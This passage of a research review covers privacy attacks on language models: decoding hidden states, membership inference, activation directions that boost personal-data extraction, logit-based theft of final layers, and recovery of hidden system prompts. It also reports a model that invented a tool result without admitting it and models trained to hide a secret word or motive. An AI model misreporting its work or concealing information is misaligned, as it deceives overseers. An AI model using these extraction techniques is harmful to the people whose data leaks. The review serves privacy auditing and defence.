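Even so, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions reveal traits that can be inferred from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation. They can also expose things the model keeps out of its replies. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gave a model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. The model sometimes invented a result without admitting it, and descriptions of its hidden states contained phrases such as "mock license records". However, the test's results varied widely between training runs, so the researchers didn't use it to compare types of autoencoder.

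### How far to trust a description

Descriptions capture themes much better than details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. An attacker might likewise learn that a user asked about a medicine but get its name wrong, and the name is what suggests the diagnosis.

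The researchers found two partial checks on whether a claim is true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and deleting a true claim tends to harm the rebuilt state more than deleting a false one. An attacker with several hidden states could also use the first check. Both checks are rough, whereas someone who recovers an exact prompt can test the whole result by running it through the model.

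It is unclear whether false claims become more common as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe it as growing in open models. They changed the training so that a description has to indicate the range of hidden states it could fit, instead of a single best guess. In three model families, this limited the growth in false claims and kept the descriptions just as useful. More reliable descriptions would help both auditors and attackers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness claim by claim. A privacy review would need to do the same, because a description that reveals a correct diagnosis leaks private information even if several other details are false.

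Activation oracles are often wrong too, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to when. Torrielli and colleagues tested four of them on models that had learned a secret word and avoided saying it. There were 20 possible words, so a decoder without access to the hidden states could be right at most 5% of the time. When answering in free text, the oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases. One oracle reported 100% confidence on essentially every question, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong.

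The oracles did much better when they only had to choose from the 20 words. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, and every oracle was right at least 90% of the time on the half of its answers to which it gave the highest probabilities. This is worrying for privacy because attackers often have a shortlist. An insurer, for example, may only need to know which of a few expensive conditions an applicant has. Real diagnoses may be harder to distinguish than deliberately implanted words. Torrielli and colleagues used no personal data, but they warn that someone could use the same tools on models fine-tuned on private records.

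A decoder can also fail to report something that is clearly present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the hidden states of models that each concealed one word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Each oracle became worse at reading its own model, though the researchers had expected it to become an expert. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. On a model concealing both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon".

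A simple probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not output it. The study covered five words and one 8-billion-parameter model, but it shows that a laboratory can't rule out private information in a set of hidden states by asking a decoder whether they contain any. For a known attribute, such as a diagnosis, training a probe is a better test.

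### What a decoder adds to an attack

An attacker who has the chatbot's weights and one layer's hidden states for the whole lithium question can recover the question exactly, then ask any good chatbot what condition the user probably has. A decoder would give a less reliable version of the same answer, so it adds little marginal leakage to this attack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score well on all their main tests of whether descriptions are informative.

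Auditors, by contrast, usually already have the text and want to know how the model processed it. Anthropic described a test in which automated auditors, without access to the training data, investigated a model with an implanted hidden motive. Auditors using a natural language autoencoder discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time, while those using other interpretability tools discovered it less than 3% of the time. Auditors can also treat a description that may be false as a lead and check it against other evidence.

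A decoder is more likely to help an attacker who has only one or a few hidden states. An operator might log only the last token's state so that a probe can flag dangerous requests. SipIt can't reconstruct the input from that state alone, but a natural language autoencoder can produce a description from it. Since these descriptions sometimes quote the input, even such a small log could reveal part of a request. But researchers designed the main decoder tests for auditors, and the tests don't measure how often a decoder recovers a stranger's name or illness from a single state.

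The attacker would also need a decoder for the right model or a closely related one. For a closed model, outsiders have neither a released decoder nor the weights that SipIt requires, so the operator's staff, cloud provider and auditors, who already have privileged access, are best placed to read the hidden states of the model's users.

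## Training data: membership tests and memorised personal details

Stolen hidden states and embeddings expose people whose text a model has processed, but a model's internals may also expose people who never used it, if their records were in its training data. In the earlier example, a developer trained a chatbot further on a bipolar clinic's files. An insurer who has one patient's file could test whether the chatbot was trained on it, while someone without a file could try to make the chatbot reproduce patients' names and phone numbers. Researchers have used interpretability methods for both purposes. One of their membership tests has a nearly perfect published score, but much of that score probably comes from differences between old and new texts.

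### From prediction error to attention patterns

Most membership tests for language models start from the model's error on a text, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each next word. However, the error is also low on simple or formulaic texts that the model never trained on, so researchers have tried many ways to correct for a text's difficulty.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, looked at hidden states instead. (They are a different group from the Liu, Wu and colleagues who studied heat maps.) They assumed that a model represents texts from its training data differently from new ones, so a probe could tell them apart. They had no list of the model's training texts to train the probe on, so they trained a copy of the model on half of a set of new texts and trained the probe to distinguish the two halves. They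 then used the probe on the original model.

The probe improved only slightly on older methods. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of short Wikipedia extracts, its AUC was 0.70 for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.66 for the best method that used only the model's predictions. On abstracts of research papers, the figures for a larger model were 0.60 and 0.56. In both benchmarks, the non-members were newer than the members. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on two sets of exam-style questions. The members and non-members in this test came from the same sets, and the probe did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52.

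Two years later, *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reported far better results from a different part of the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes weights that determine how much that token draws on each earlier one. In the lithium question, for example, "lithium" might draw heavily on "ibuprofen". Researchers often study these weights to see how information moves through a model.

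Zaree and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's attention patterns for texts labelled as members or non-members of its training data. On the shortest WikiMIA extracts, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 and found 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The best older method they tested on that model found 13.3%.

They attribute this to memorisation, which they expect to concentrate attention. In one passage they report that slightly altering a text shifts attention more for members than for non-members, but in another they report that attention stays more stable for members. The classifier doesn't depend on which is right, because it learns from the labels whatever pattern separates the two groups. That pattern may have nothing to do with memorisation.

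### Telling old texts from new ones

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are from 2023 onwards. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising which period a text comes from.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that never use the model under attack. On the WikiMIA benchmark, a classifier that checked only whether all the dates in a text were before 2023 identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Another, which used only which words a text contained, identified 94.7%. The best published attack at the time, which did use the model, identified 43.2%. Blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined.

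The differences between members and non-members can be hard to notice. One benchmark used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and matched the two groups by publication date. But the library had at some point changed the standard text at the front of its books, including links whose endings changed from ".htm" to ".html". A blind classifier using such details found 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best real attack. When Das and colleagues used only the books' own text, they still found 16.6%.

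AttenMIA appeared after this criticism, and its WikiMIA score is higher than any that Das and colleagues examined. But its classifier was trained on the same kind of labels as the blind classifiers. Attention patterns depend on a text's words and structure, so they could also reveal when it was written. This would help explain why the earlier probe did so much worse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues split their training texts at random, so the probe could not learn to tell old texts from new ones.

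*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each membership test on a second model trained on entirely different data, a control that would help settle the matter here. Any success on the second model must come from differences between the texts or records themselves, so only the additional accuracy on the real target is evidence of leakage. Zaree and colleagues do not report this control. Without it, the 0.996 shows that attention patterns can separate two groups of Wikipedia pages, but it is unclear how much of the separation reflects membership.

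### Results on better-matched texts

Zaree and colleagues also tested their attack on MIMIR, a benchmark that avoids the difference in dates. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) created it in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* from the Pile, a public collection of texts, taking members from its training part and non-members from its held-out part. As *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) notes, the texts were shuffled before the split, so the two groups should not differ much.

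On this natural split, Duan and colleagues tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source of text except computer code. When they removed non-members that shared many seven-token sequences with the training data, the attacks looked much stronger. On medical papers, for instance, the AUC of one attack rose from 0.51 to 0.79. They warn against building benchmarks this way, because the remaining non-members are unusually unlike the training data.

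AttenMIA's average AUC on MIMIR was between 0.83 and 0.87 for three model sizes, and it found 42% to 51% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures are still impressive, but Zaree and colleagues probably used the filtered texts. The table compares results for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first two results columns show each group's AUC for nearly the same simple attack, which uses only the model's error.

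| Source of texts | Simple attack, natural split (Duan and colleagues) | Simple attack (Zaree and colleagues) | AttenMIA | Members AttenMIA found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Computer code | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Medical papers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Papers from arXiv | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 21% |
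| Hacker News discussions | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 19% |
| General web pages | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 6% |

The simple attack did better for Zaree and colleagues in every row, by 0.37 on mathematics problems but only 0.03 on web pages. Its two columns should be close if both groups had used the same texts. The larger this gain was for a source, the better AttenMIA did on it, as one would expect if both attacks benefit from non-members that look unlike the training data.

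The bottom rows are therefore probably the most informative. On web pages, AttenMIA's AUC was 0.71 and the simple attack's was 0.54, so attention may well carry some information about membership. Even this difference doesn't show how much attention adds, because AttenMIA learned from labelled examples and the simple attack did not. A fair comparison would train the same kind of classifier on the model's output probabilities.

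Zaree and colleagues found that their attack worked almost equally well on models trained on data with duplicate texts removed. They conclude that removing duplicates is inadequate protection. That may be true, but a classifier that mostly recognised differences between the texts would produce the same result.

### Thousands of comparison models

The weak results on MIMIR's natural split might mean only that the attacks were weak. The stronger attack by Carlini and colleagues needs comparison models, which take an enormous amount of compute to train when the target is a large language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used this attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on random selections of web text. Because the selection was random,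 the attack could not exploit differences in date or style between the texts a model had trained on and those it had not.

When the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, as is common practice, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. More comparison models would probably not have helped much, since doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

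Repeated training made the attack more effective. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.62 when the model trained once on a set of texts, and 0.74 when it trained twice on half of them. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. A developer who adapts a chatbot using a few thousand patient files may well train it on them several times, so those patients could face a greater risk than someone whose blog post was among billions of web pages.

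Hayes and colleagues found that even a very well-resourced attacker gets limited information from a model's predictions when the model has trained on each text once. They describe their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve, but their attack used only each model's error on a text, so the limit may not apply to attacks that read hidden states or attention. No one seems to have tested attention patterns under equally careful conditions. The models in the study were also far smaller than today's commercial ones.

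### Membership tests from text alone

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, built a membership test that needs only the text a model returns, so it can be used even when the operator hides the model's internals and probabilities. The test gives the model the beginning of a document, asks for many continuations, and measures how much of the real ending appears in them.

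Hallinan and colleagues report that this text-only test worked on average 95% as well as "white-box" attacks on WikiMIA. They use "white-box" to mean attacks that use the model's error or word probabilities, and none of these read hidden states. The percentage makes the test look closer to those attacks than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.50. For the largest Llama model, the text-only test scored 0.65 and the best competing attack scored 0.74, so the test's advantage over guessing was about 60% as large.

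They also built a harder version of WikiMIA, in which the members are old versions of Wikipedia articles and the non-members are recent versions of the same articles. The text-only test equalled or beat its rivals for every Llama model, but the scores were low, between 0.55 and 0.64. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.83 on a benchmark of old and new articles and 0.55 on the harder one. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since a revised article can share many sentences with the old version. Still, the drop again suggests that differences in subject matter account for much of the success on easier benchmarks.

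For a laboratory deciding whether to expose a model's internals, these results lower the estimated accuracy of both the attacks that use internals and the baseline tests that don't. A membership test that uses only text provides some information, and the best controlled tests of predictions provide a little more. Hidden states added one or two percentage points of AUC when Liu, Zhu and colleagues drew members and non-members from the same sets of questions. AttenMIA may add more, but its published comparisons can't show how much.

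### How often a positive result is right

Even if AttenMIA's best result were entirely due to membership, most of the documents it flags could be non-members. Suppose an attacker has 1,001,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data. At the reported rates, the attack would flag 879 of the members and 1% of the million non-members, which is 10,000 documents. Only about 8% of the 10,879 flagged documents would be members.

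The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Here the ratio is 87.9, so prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of 8%. If an insurer already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular patient's file was in the data, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 88 to 1, or 99%. The test is therefore nearly useless for searching a large archive, but it could be very damaging to a person whose file is already suspected of being in the data.

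The false-positive rate in this calculation is uncertain. The benchmark of short WikiMIA texts has only 389 non-members. Zaree and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on one part at a time, so each test probably had about 78 non-members, and one false alarm would have put the rate above 1%. If the true rate were 3%, the attacker with a million documents would have 30,000 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of the flagged documents would be members.

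The controlled experiment by Hayes and colleagues gives a much lower ratio. Half the texts in their pool were members. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently labelled as members, 713 were members and 287 were not, a ratio of about 2.5. For the insurer, this would raise a probability of 50% to 71%. For the attacker with a million documents, about one flag in 400 would be right.

Results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that many predictions could change when they retrained the target model with the texts in a different order. An insurer with one file and one model can't retrain it to check the result. Longer texts and those that appeared late in training tended to be easier to identify.

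A negative result can also mislead. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts. They set an attack's threshold to wrongly flag 10% of real non-members, and the attack flagged less than 1% of the near-copies. The altered texts were not members by the strict definition, so the attack was right. But if the clinic had changed a few words in a patient's file before training, a test with the original file could come back negative even though the model had learned the diagnosis.

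### Copyright and privacy audits

Many of the researchers who develop these tests want to hold developers to account. Developers often keep their training data secret, and a reliable test could help an author show that a company used their book without permission. It could also help an auditor find personal records in a model, check whether a developer removed data on request, or detect that a model was trained on benchmark questions. These uses need strong evidence, and Das and colleagues argue that the tests they examined can't provide it. For example, a publisher that compared its old articles with its new ones could easily appear to prove that a company had trained on the old ones, when the test had only detected their age.

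Auditors have an advantage over most attackers, because they can often test many documents at once. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests do work on large language models when they combine the evidence from many documents. If the documents are either all members or all non-members, and their scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread, then the AUC for a set of n documents is

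AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁)),

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. A test with an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, barely better than guessing, would reach 0.90 on sets of 100.

Real documents from one author are not independent, so the improvement would usually be smaller. Small differences in style or date also add up across a collection, just as real evidence of membership does. A control on a model that didn't train on the documents is therefore even more important for a collection than for a single document. Attackers could benefit from testing collections as well as auditors. Most patients have one file at the clinic, but someone who has written thousands of forum posts or emails may be as easy to test for as a publisher's archive.

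### From recognising a text to reproducing it

A membership test requires the attacker to have the record already. Extraction would be worse for the patients, because the model itself would supply their details. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two risks, although researchers have often assumed that they go together because both depend on memorisation. Of the 713 training texts that their attack had most confidently and correctly identified, they couldn't extract any with a meaningful probability. For the easiest one, an attacker who knew the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. A laboratory that measures only membership leakage could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of extraction.

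Zaree and colleagues used AttenMIA, a membership test, to pick out memorised passages from text generated by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with how closely each passage matched the real continuation of a web page, compared with 0.32 for the best older measure. But they calculated this only on the 1,000 closest and 1,000 most distant matches out of 14,000, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. One of their two examples of success is an alphabetical list of countries from Estonia to Gibraltar, which a model could produce without having memorised any particular page.

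### An internal direction that increases leakage

Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, used interpretability methods to find a direction in a model's hidden states that is associated with producing personally identifiable information (PII). When they sampled large amounts of text, strengthening this direction often made the model reveal more email addresses, phone numbers and names from its training data. They needed the model's weights, but not the training data or any real personal details.

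Marchyok and colleagues had first trained the models further on one of two collections of real emails, so the models had not merely picked up these details from the web. One collection contains over 500,000 messages from the energy company Enron, and the other over 174,000 messages between members of a web standards body. They trained two of the three models on the emails four times, and the third once. These conditions resemble a company adapting a model to its own correspondence, or the clinic's developer training on patient files. The results are weak evidence of how much personal information an ordinary public model would reveal.

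The researchers added the direction to two existing extraction methods and counted how many different details from the emails appeared in 200,000 generated texts. The largest increase was for Llama-3-8B on the Enron emails, where the number of names rose from 38,411 to 51,810. The direction helped one method in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, email collection and type of detail, and the other method in 12.

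Some of those improvements were tiny, such as 144 phone numbers instead of 143, and could easily be due to chance. Some failures were large, such as the drop from 3,840 email addresses to 273 with Llama-3-8B on the other email collection. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which result to expect, but anyone with the weights could try both ways and keep everything they found. The methods recovered partly different details, so even a version that finds fewer in total can add new ones.

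Names are the least convincing evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce a common name by chance. Marchyok and colleagues also trained the smallest model with differential privacy on the standards body's emails. The simpler extraction method then recovered 25 email addresses, down from 716, and no phone numbers, down from 135, but it still recovered 3,376 names, down from 4,017. Many of the names in that collection were therefore probably guessable. This concern is weaker for the Enron emails, where the number of names recovered fell by about two-thirds.

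Email addresses and phone numbers are harder to guess, and the direction increased the number extracted too. On the Enron emails, with the model Phi-2 and the simpler extraction method, email addresses rose 35%, from 4,841 to 6,542, and phone numbers rose 52%, from 2,299 to 3,506. Even without the direction, the attack worked well and the leak was serious.

The counts include only details that appear in the emails. The models also generate plausible but made-up details, and an attacker without the emails would have to work out which were real. A membership test might help, but its false alarms would again be a problem if most of the generated details were made up.

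### Using the same findings to reduce leakage

Removing the direction had the opposite effect. Marchyok and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. In the best result that left the quality of the text intact, the number of names leaked from the Enron emails fell by 16%, from 21,651 to 18,089. Across the tests in which the text stayed readable, the reductions ranged from about 5% to 67%.

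In one setting, the model's output broke down into meaningless text after the removal. The more sophisticated extraction method recovered no email addresses or phone numbers from the Enron emails, and the number of names fell from 21,884 to 366, so the removal would have looked like an excellent defence if judged only by the number of leaked details. The researchers didn't report the removal on the two larger models, so it isn't known whether the better results would carry over.

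*PrivacyScalpel*, by Frikha and colleagues (2025), makes a more selective change. It uses features learned by a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the parts of a model's hidden states linked to personal information. Marchyok and colleagues say it focuses on features of individual private records, whereas their own direction affects many records at once. A narrower change might damage the rest of the model's output less, but a developer would have to find the relevant features for each kind of record it wants to protect.

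Who benefits from these findings depends on who has the weights. If the clinic's developer keeps the chatbot on its own servers, it can suppress the leakage for every user, and outsiders can't strengthen the direction because they can't access the hidden states. If it releases the weights, anyone can strengthen the direction or undo a suppression that the developer applied only while running the model. Releasing the weights also puts more than personal data at risk, because changes to a model's internals can weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

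The developer can also use the direction before a release. The direction brings out different details from those that ordinary prompts recover, so an audit that includes it will find memorised records that other tests miss. Unlike an outside attacker, the developer has the patient files and can check exactly which of the generated details are real.

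## Model outputs that reveal internals and hidden prompts

Even when an operator keeps its model's weights and hidden states on its own servers, the outputs it sends to customers can reveal information about them. Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text. The model computes these probabilities directly from its last hidden state, and researchers have used them to measure commercial models, copy part of their weights and reconstruct hidden prompts.

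### A toy model with four words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. It calculates the scores z by multiplying the final hidden state h by a matrix of weights W, the model's final layer:

z = Wh.

Suppose a model knows only four words and its hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Its final layer might produce these scores:

| Word | Score | h = (1, 3) | h = (2, 1) | h = (3, 4) |
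|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | h₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No | h₂ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Maybe | h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Ask | 2h₂ − h₁ | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. The scores for "yes" and "no" determine the other two, so every set of scores this model can produce is a combination of any two independent sets. Someone who collected hundreds of sets could therefore work out that the hidden state has two numbers without seeing h or W.

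Four scores mark a point in four-dimensional space, but all of this model's points lie on one flat, two-dimensional sheet. The position of the sheet depends on W, so the scores also reveal something about the weights. They don't determine W completely, because doubling every weight and halving every hidden state would give the same scores. More generally,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

for any invertible matrix G, which here is 2 by 2. An observer can recover WG but can't tell what G is.

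Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so its 32,000 scores span at most 8,192 dimensions. Services usually return probabilities instead of scores, but this hides little, because the logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token.

Researchers first studied the low-rank structure of language model outputs as a limit on what the models can express, and later as a source of information leaks. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds similar structure in the scores for whole sequences of tokens, so the pattern may not be confined to the final layer.

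### Stealing the final layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that outsiders could exploit this structure in commercial models. They first tested the attack on six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

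With OpenAI's permission, they then recovered the final layers of two of its older models, ada (hidden size 1,024) for about $4 and babbage (hidden size 2,048) for about $12. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both sizes. They did not extract the final layers of these models, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for the "instruct" version and $8,000 for the chat version.

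The attack recovered no more than the final layer of any model. In LLaMA 65B, that layer contains about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%, and the attack recovers it only up to an unknown matrix G. The method depends on the final layer being linear, so a single nonlinear step stops it from reaching the layer before. An attacker can reconstruct an entire small network from gradient explanations, but nobody has shown anything similar for a commercial language model.

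Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though it might help later attacks. The hidden size gives a competitor a rough idea of how large a model is. Neither the layer nor the hidden size would let an outsider read the hidden states of the lithium conversation.

### Disclosure and the changes to interfaces

In a post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers describe how they disclosed the attack. They had the idea in 2020 but didn't realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers waited for both changes before publishing.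 They deleted the data they had extracted and, at OpenAI's request, left out the GPT-3.5 sizes.

Withholding the sizes may have achieved little, because another group had found the same weakness independently. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of 4,096 for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The estimate is uncertain, since their measurements indicated a size between 4,600 and 4,650 and they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. If 4,096 is correct, about 500 of the nearly 6,000 outputs they collected were faulty, although the same method had given exact answers on open models.

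The attack was cheap because OpenAI and Google let customers combine logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, with an option that returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Both companies then restricted the combination, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to it.

Soon after the change, a developer reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that logit bias still influenced which words the model chose but no longer changed the returned probabilities. The developer had used logit bias and the returned probabilities together to track particular tokens, and could now see only the probabilities of the most likely ones. A researcher who wanted to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have the same problem whenever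 enough other words were more likely. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found that the service now returned the top 20 probabilities instead of the top five, which partly compensated for the loss.

OpenAI still offers logit bias on supported models, and developers use it to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Removing it altogether would have been a stronger defence but would have ended these uses. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack and keep some of the benefit.

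Finlayson and colleagues showed that outside auditors can use the sheet on which a model's scores lie as a signature of the model. If a service's scores change but the sheet stays the same, the operator has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the sheet changes too, the operator has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update, and a developer could use it to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm and that services didn't need to change their interfaces.

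### How much more of the final layer can leak

The same three researchers later studied how hard it would be to remove some of the remaining uncertainty about the final layer. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the final layer, so all possible states lie on a sphere. The final layer stretches this sphere into an ellipse, whose shape narrows down the unknown G. Finding the ellipse would take five points on the sheet in the toy model, but about 34 million points for a model with a hidden size of 8,192.

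Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated that collecting enough outputs to recover a model's ellipse would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4-turbo prices. Calculating the ellipse of the largest model would take thousands of years, by a rough extrapolation from small ones. They recovered an ellipse accurately from a model with only 1 million parameters. Because the ellipse is so hard to copy, they suggest that an operator could give it to a trusted third party to help settle disputes. The third party could check whether a harmful output came from that operator's model, provided that someone had kept the log-probabilities.

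*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes a smaller leak. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so earlier attacks couldn't determine that number. Chen and Gong showed that rounding in a server's arithmetic can reveal it, even if the service returns only the chosen token. They recovered the output layer of a small model, again up to an unknown G. In their tests, changing the order of the server's calculations removed this leak without altering the model's choices. The fix doesn't hide the differences between scores, which earlier attacks could already recover.

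### What the scores reveal about an input

Output scores also carry information about what the model has just processed. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave three models an image and asked whether it contained a particular object. They then trained probes to infer other facts about the image from the hidden states or the scores for the one-word answer. The table shows the probes' accuracy for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated scenes (first results column) and photographs (second).

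| Information available to the probe | Colour of the object | Whether a person was present |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 94% |
| Several hundred output scores | 85% | 92% |
| Only the 20 highest scores | 48% | 58% |
| Only the scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 50% |
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 50% |

Some of the questions used for the colour results named the colour, such as one about a grey rubber cube, so those results overstate how much the scores reveal about things the questions didn't mention. The results for people don't have this problem, because none of those questions asked about people. With 20 scores, the probe did only slightly better than chance.

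The same study compared output scores with the tuned lens, an interpretability tool that translates each layer's hidden state into token scores. With the same number of values from each, about 70, the output scores revealed the colour 85% of the time and the tuned lens at most 65%. An operator would therefore have gained no protection in this test by withholding the tuned lens while still returning 70 output scores. Returning fewer scores would have helped much more.

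Fedzechkina and colleagues report that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 log-probabilities. A year earlier, Finlayson and colleagues had described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave access to log-probabilities. This leak matters mainly when someone other than the sender of the image obtains them, for example from a stolen log.

### Recovering hidden prompts

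Many services place hidden text before a user's message. This *system prompt* usually contains the operator's instructions, but a clinic's chatbot might also include notes about the patient. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the model's final hidden state almost certainly identifies all of this text. A full set of next-token probabilities contains nearly the same information, because anyone with those probabilities can calculate the hidden state up to an unknown linear transformation.

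Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that a model's next-token probabilities retain information about much earlier words. When they replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym, the probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mostly for very unlikely tokens. They then trained another model to reconstruct prompts of up to 64 tokens from the probabilities for a single next token. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version.

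Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens of the reply. A model often mentions part of the prompt only later in its answer, so a longer reply provides more clues. They compared their attack with the earlier one and with a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses only the text of replies. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each attack recovered exactly:

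| Attack | Instructions like the training data | Requests for code | Conversations with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of replies only (Zhang and colleagues) | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Probabilities for one token (Morris and colleagues) | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | 51% | 60% | 13% |

Probabilities for one token added little to what an attacker could learn from text, except in the conversations. Probabilities for 64 tokens seem to have added 30 percentage points on familiar instructions and more than 40 on code. These are rough estimates of the extra leakage because the attacks also differ in design.

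The improvement weakens one argument that Finlayson and colleagues made in 2024, that easier access to full probabilities was unlikely to do much harm because prompt recovery was already a known threat. A year later, all three researchers helped show that the low-dimensional structure of the scores made prompt recovery cheaper and far more successful.

The stronger attack did much worse on system prompts, with a token F1 of 38 out of 100 on one collection and 34 on another. It also worked poorly on models it had not been trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied an attack trained on Llama 2 to a Mistral model, it had an F1 of 38 on ordinary instructions, compared with 61 for the text-only method. An attacker who wanted the clinic's hidden notes would probably have to train on the clinic's own model.

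Reconstructions also tend to get names wrong. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the reconstruction kept the structure of a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but changed the book to J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

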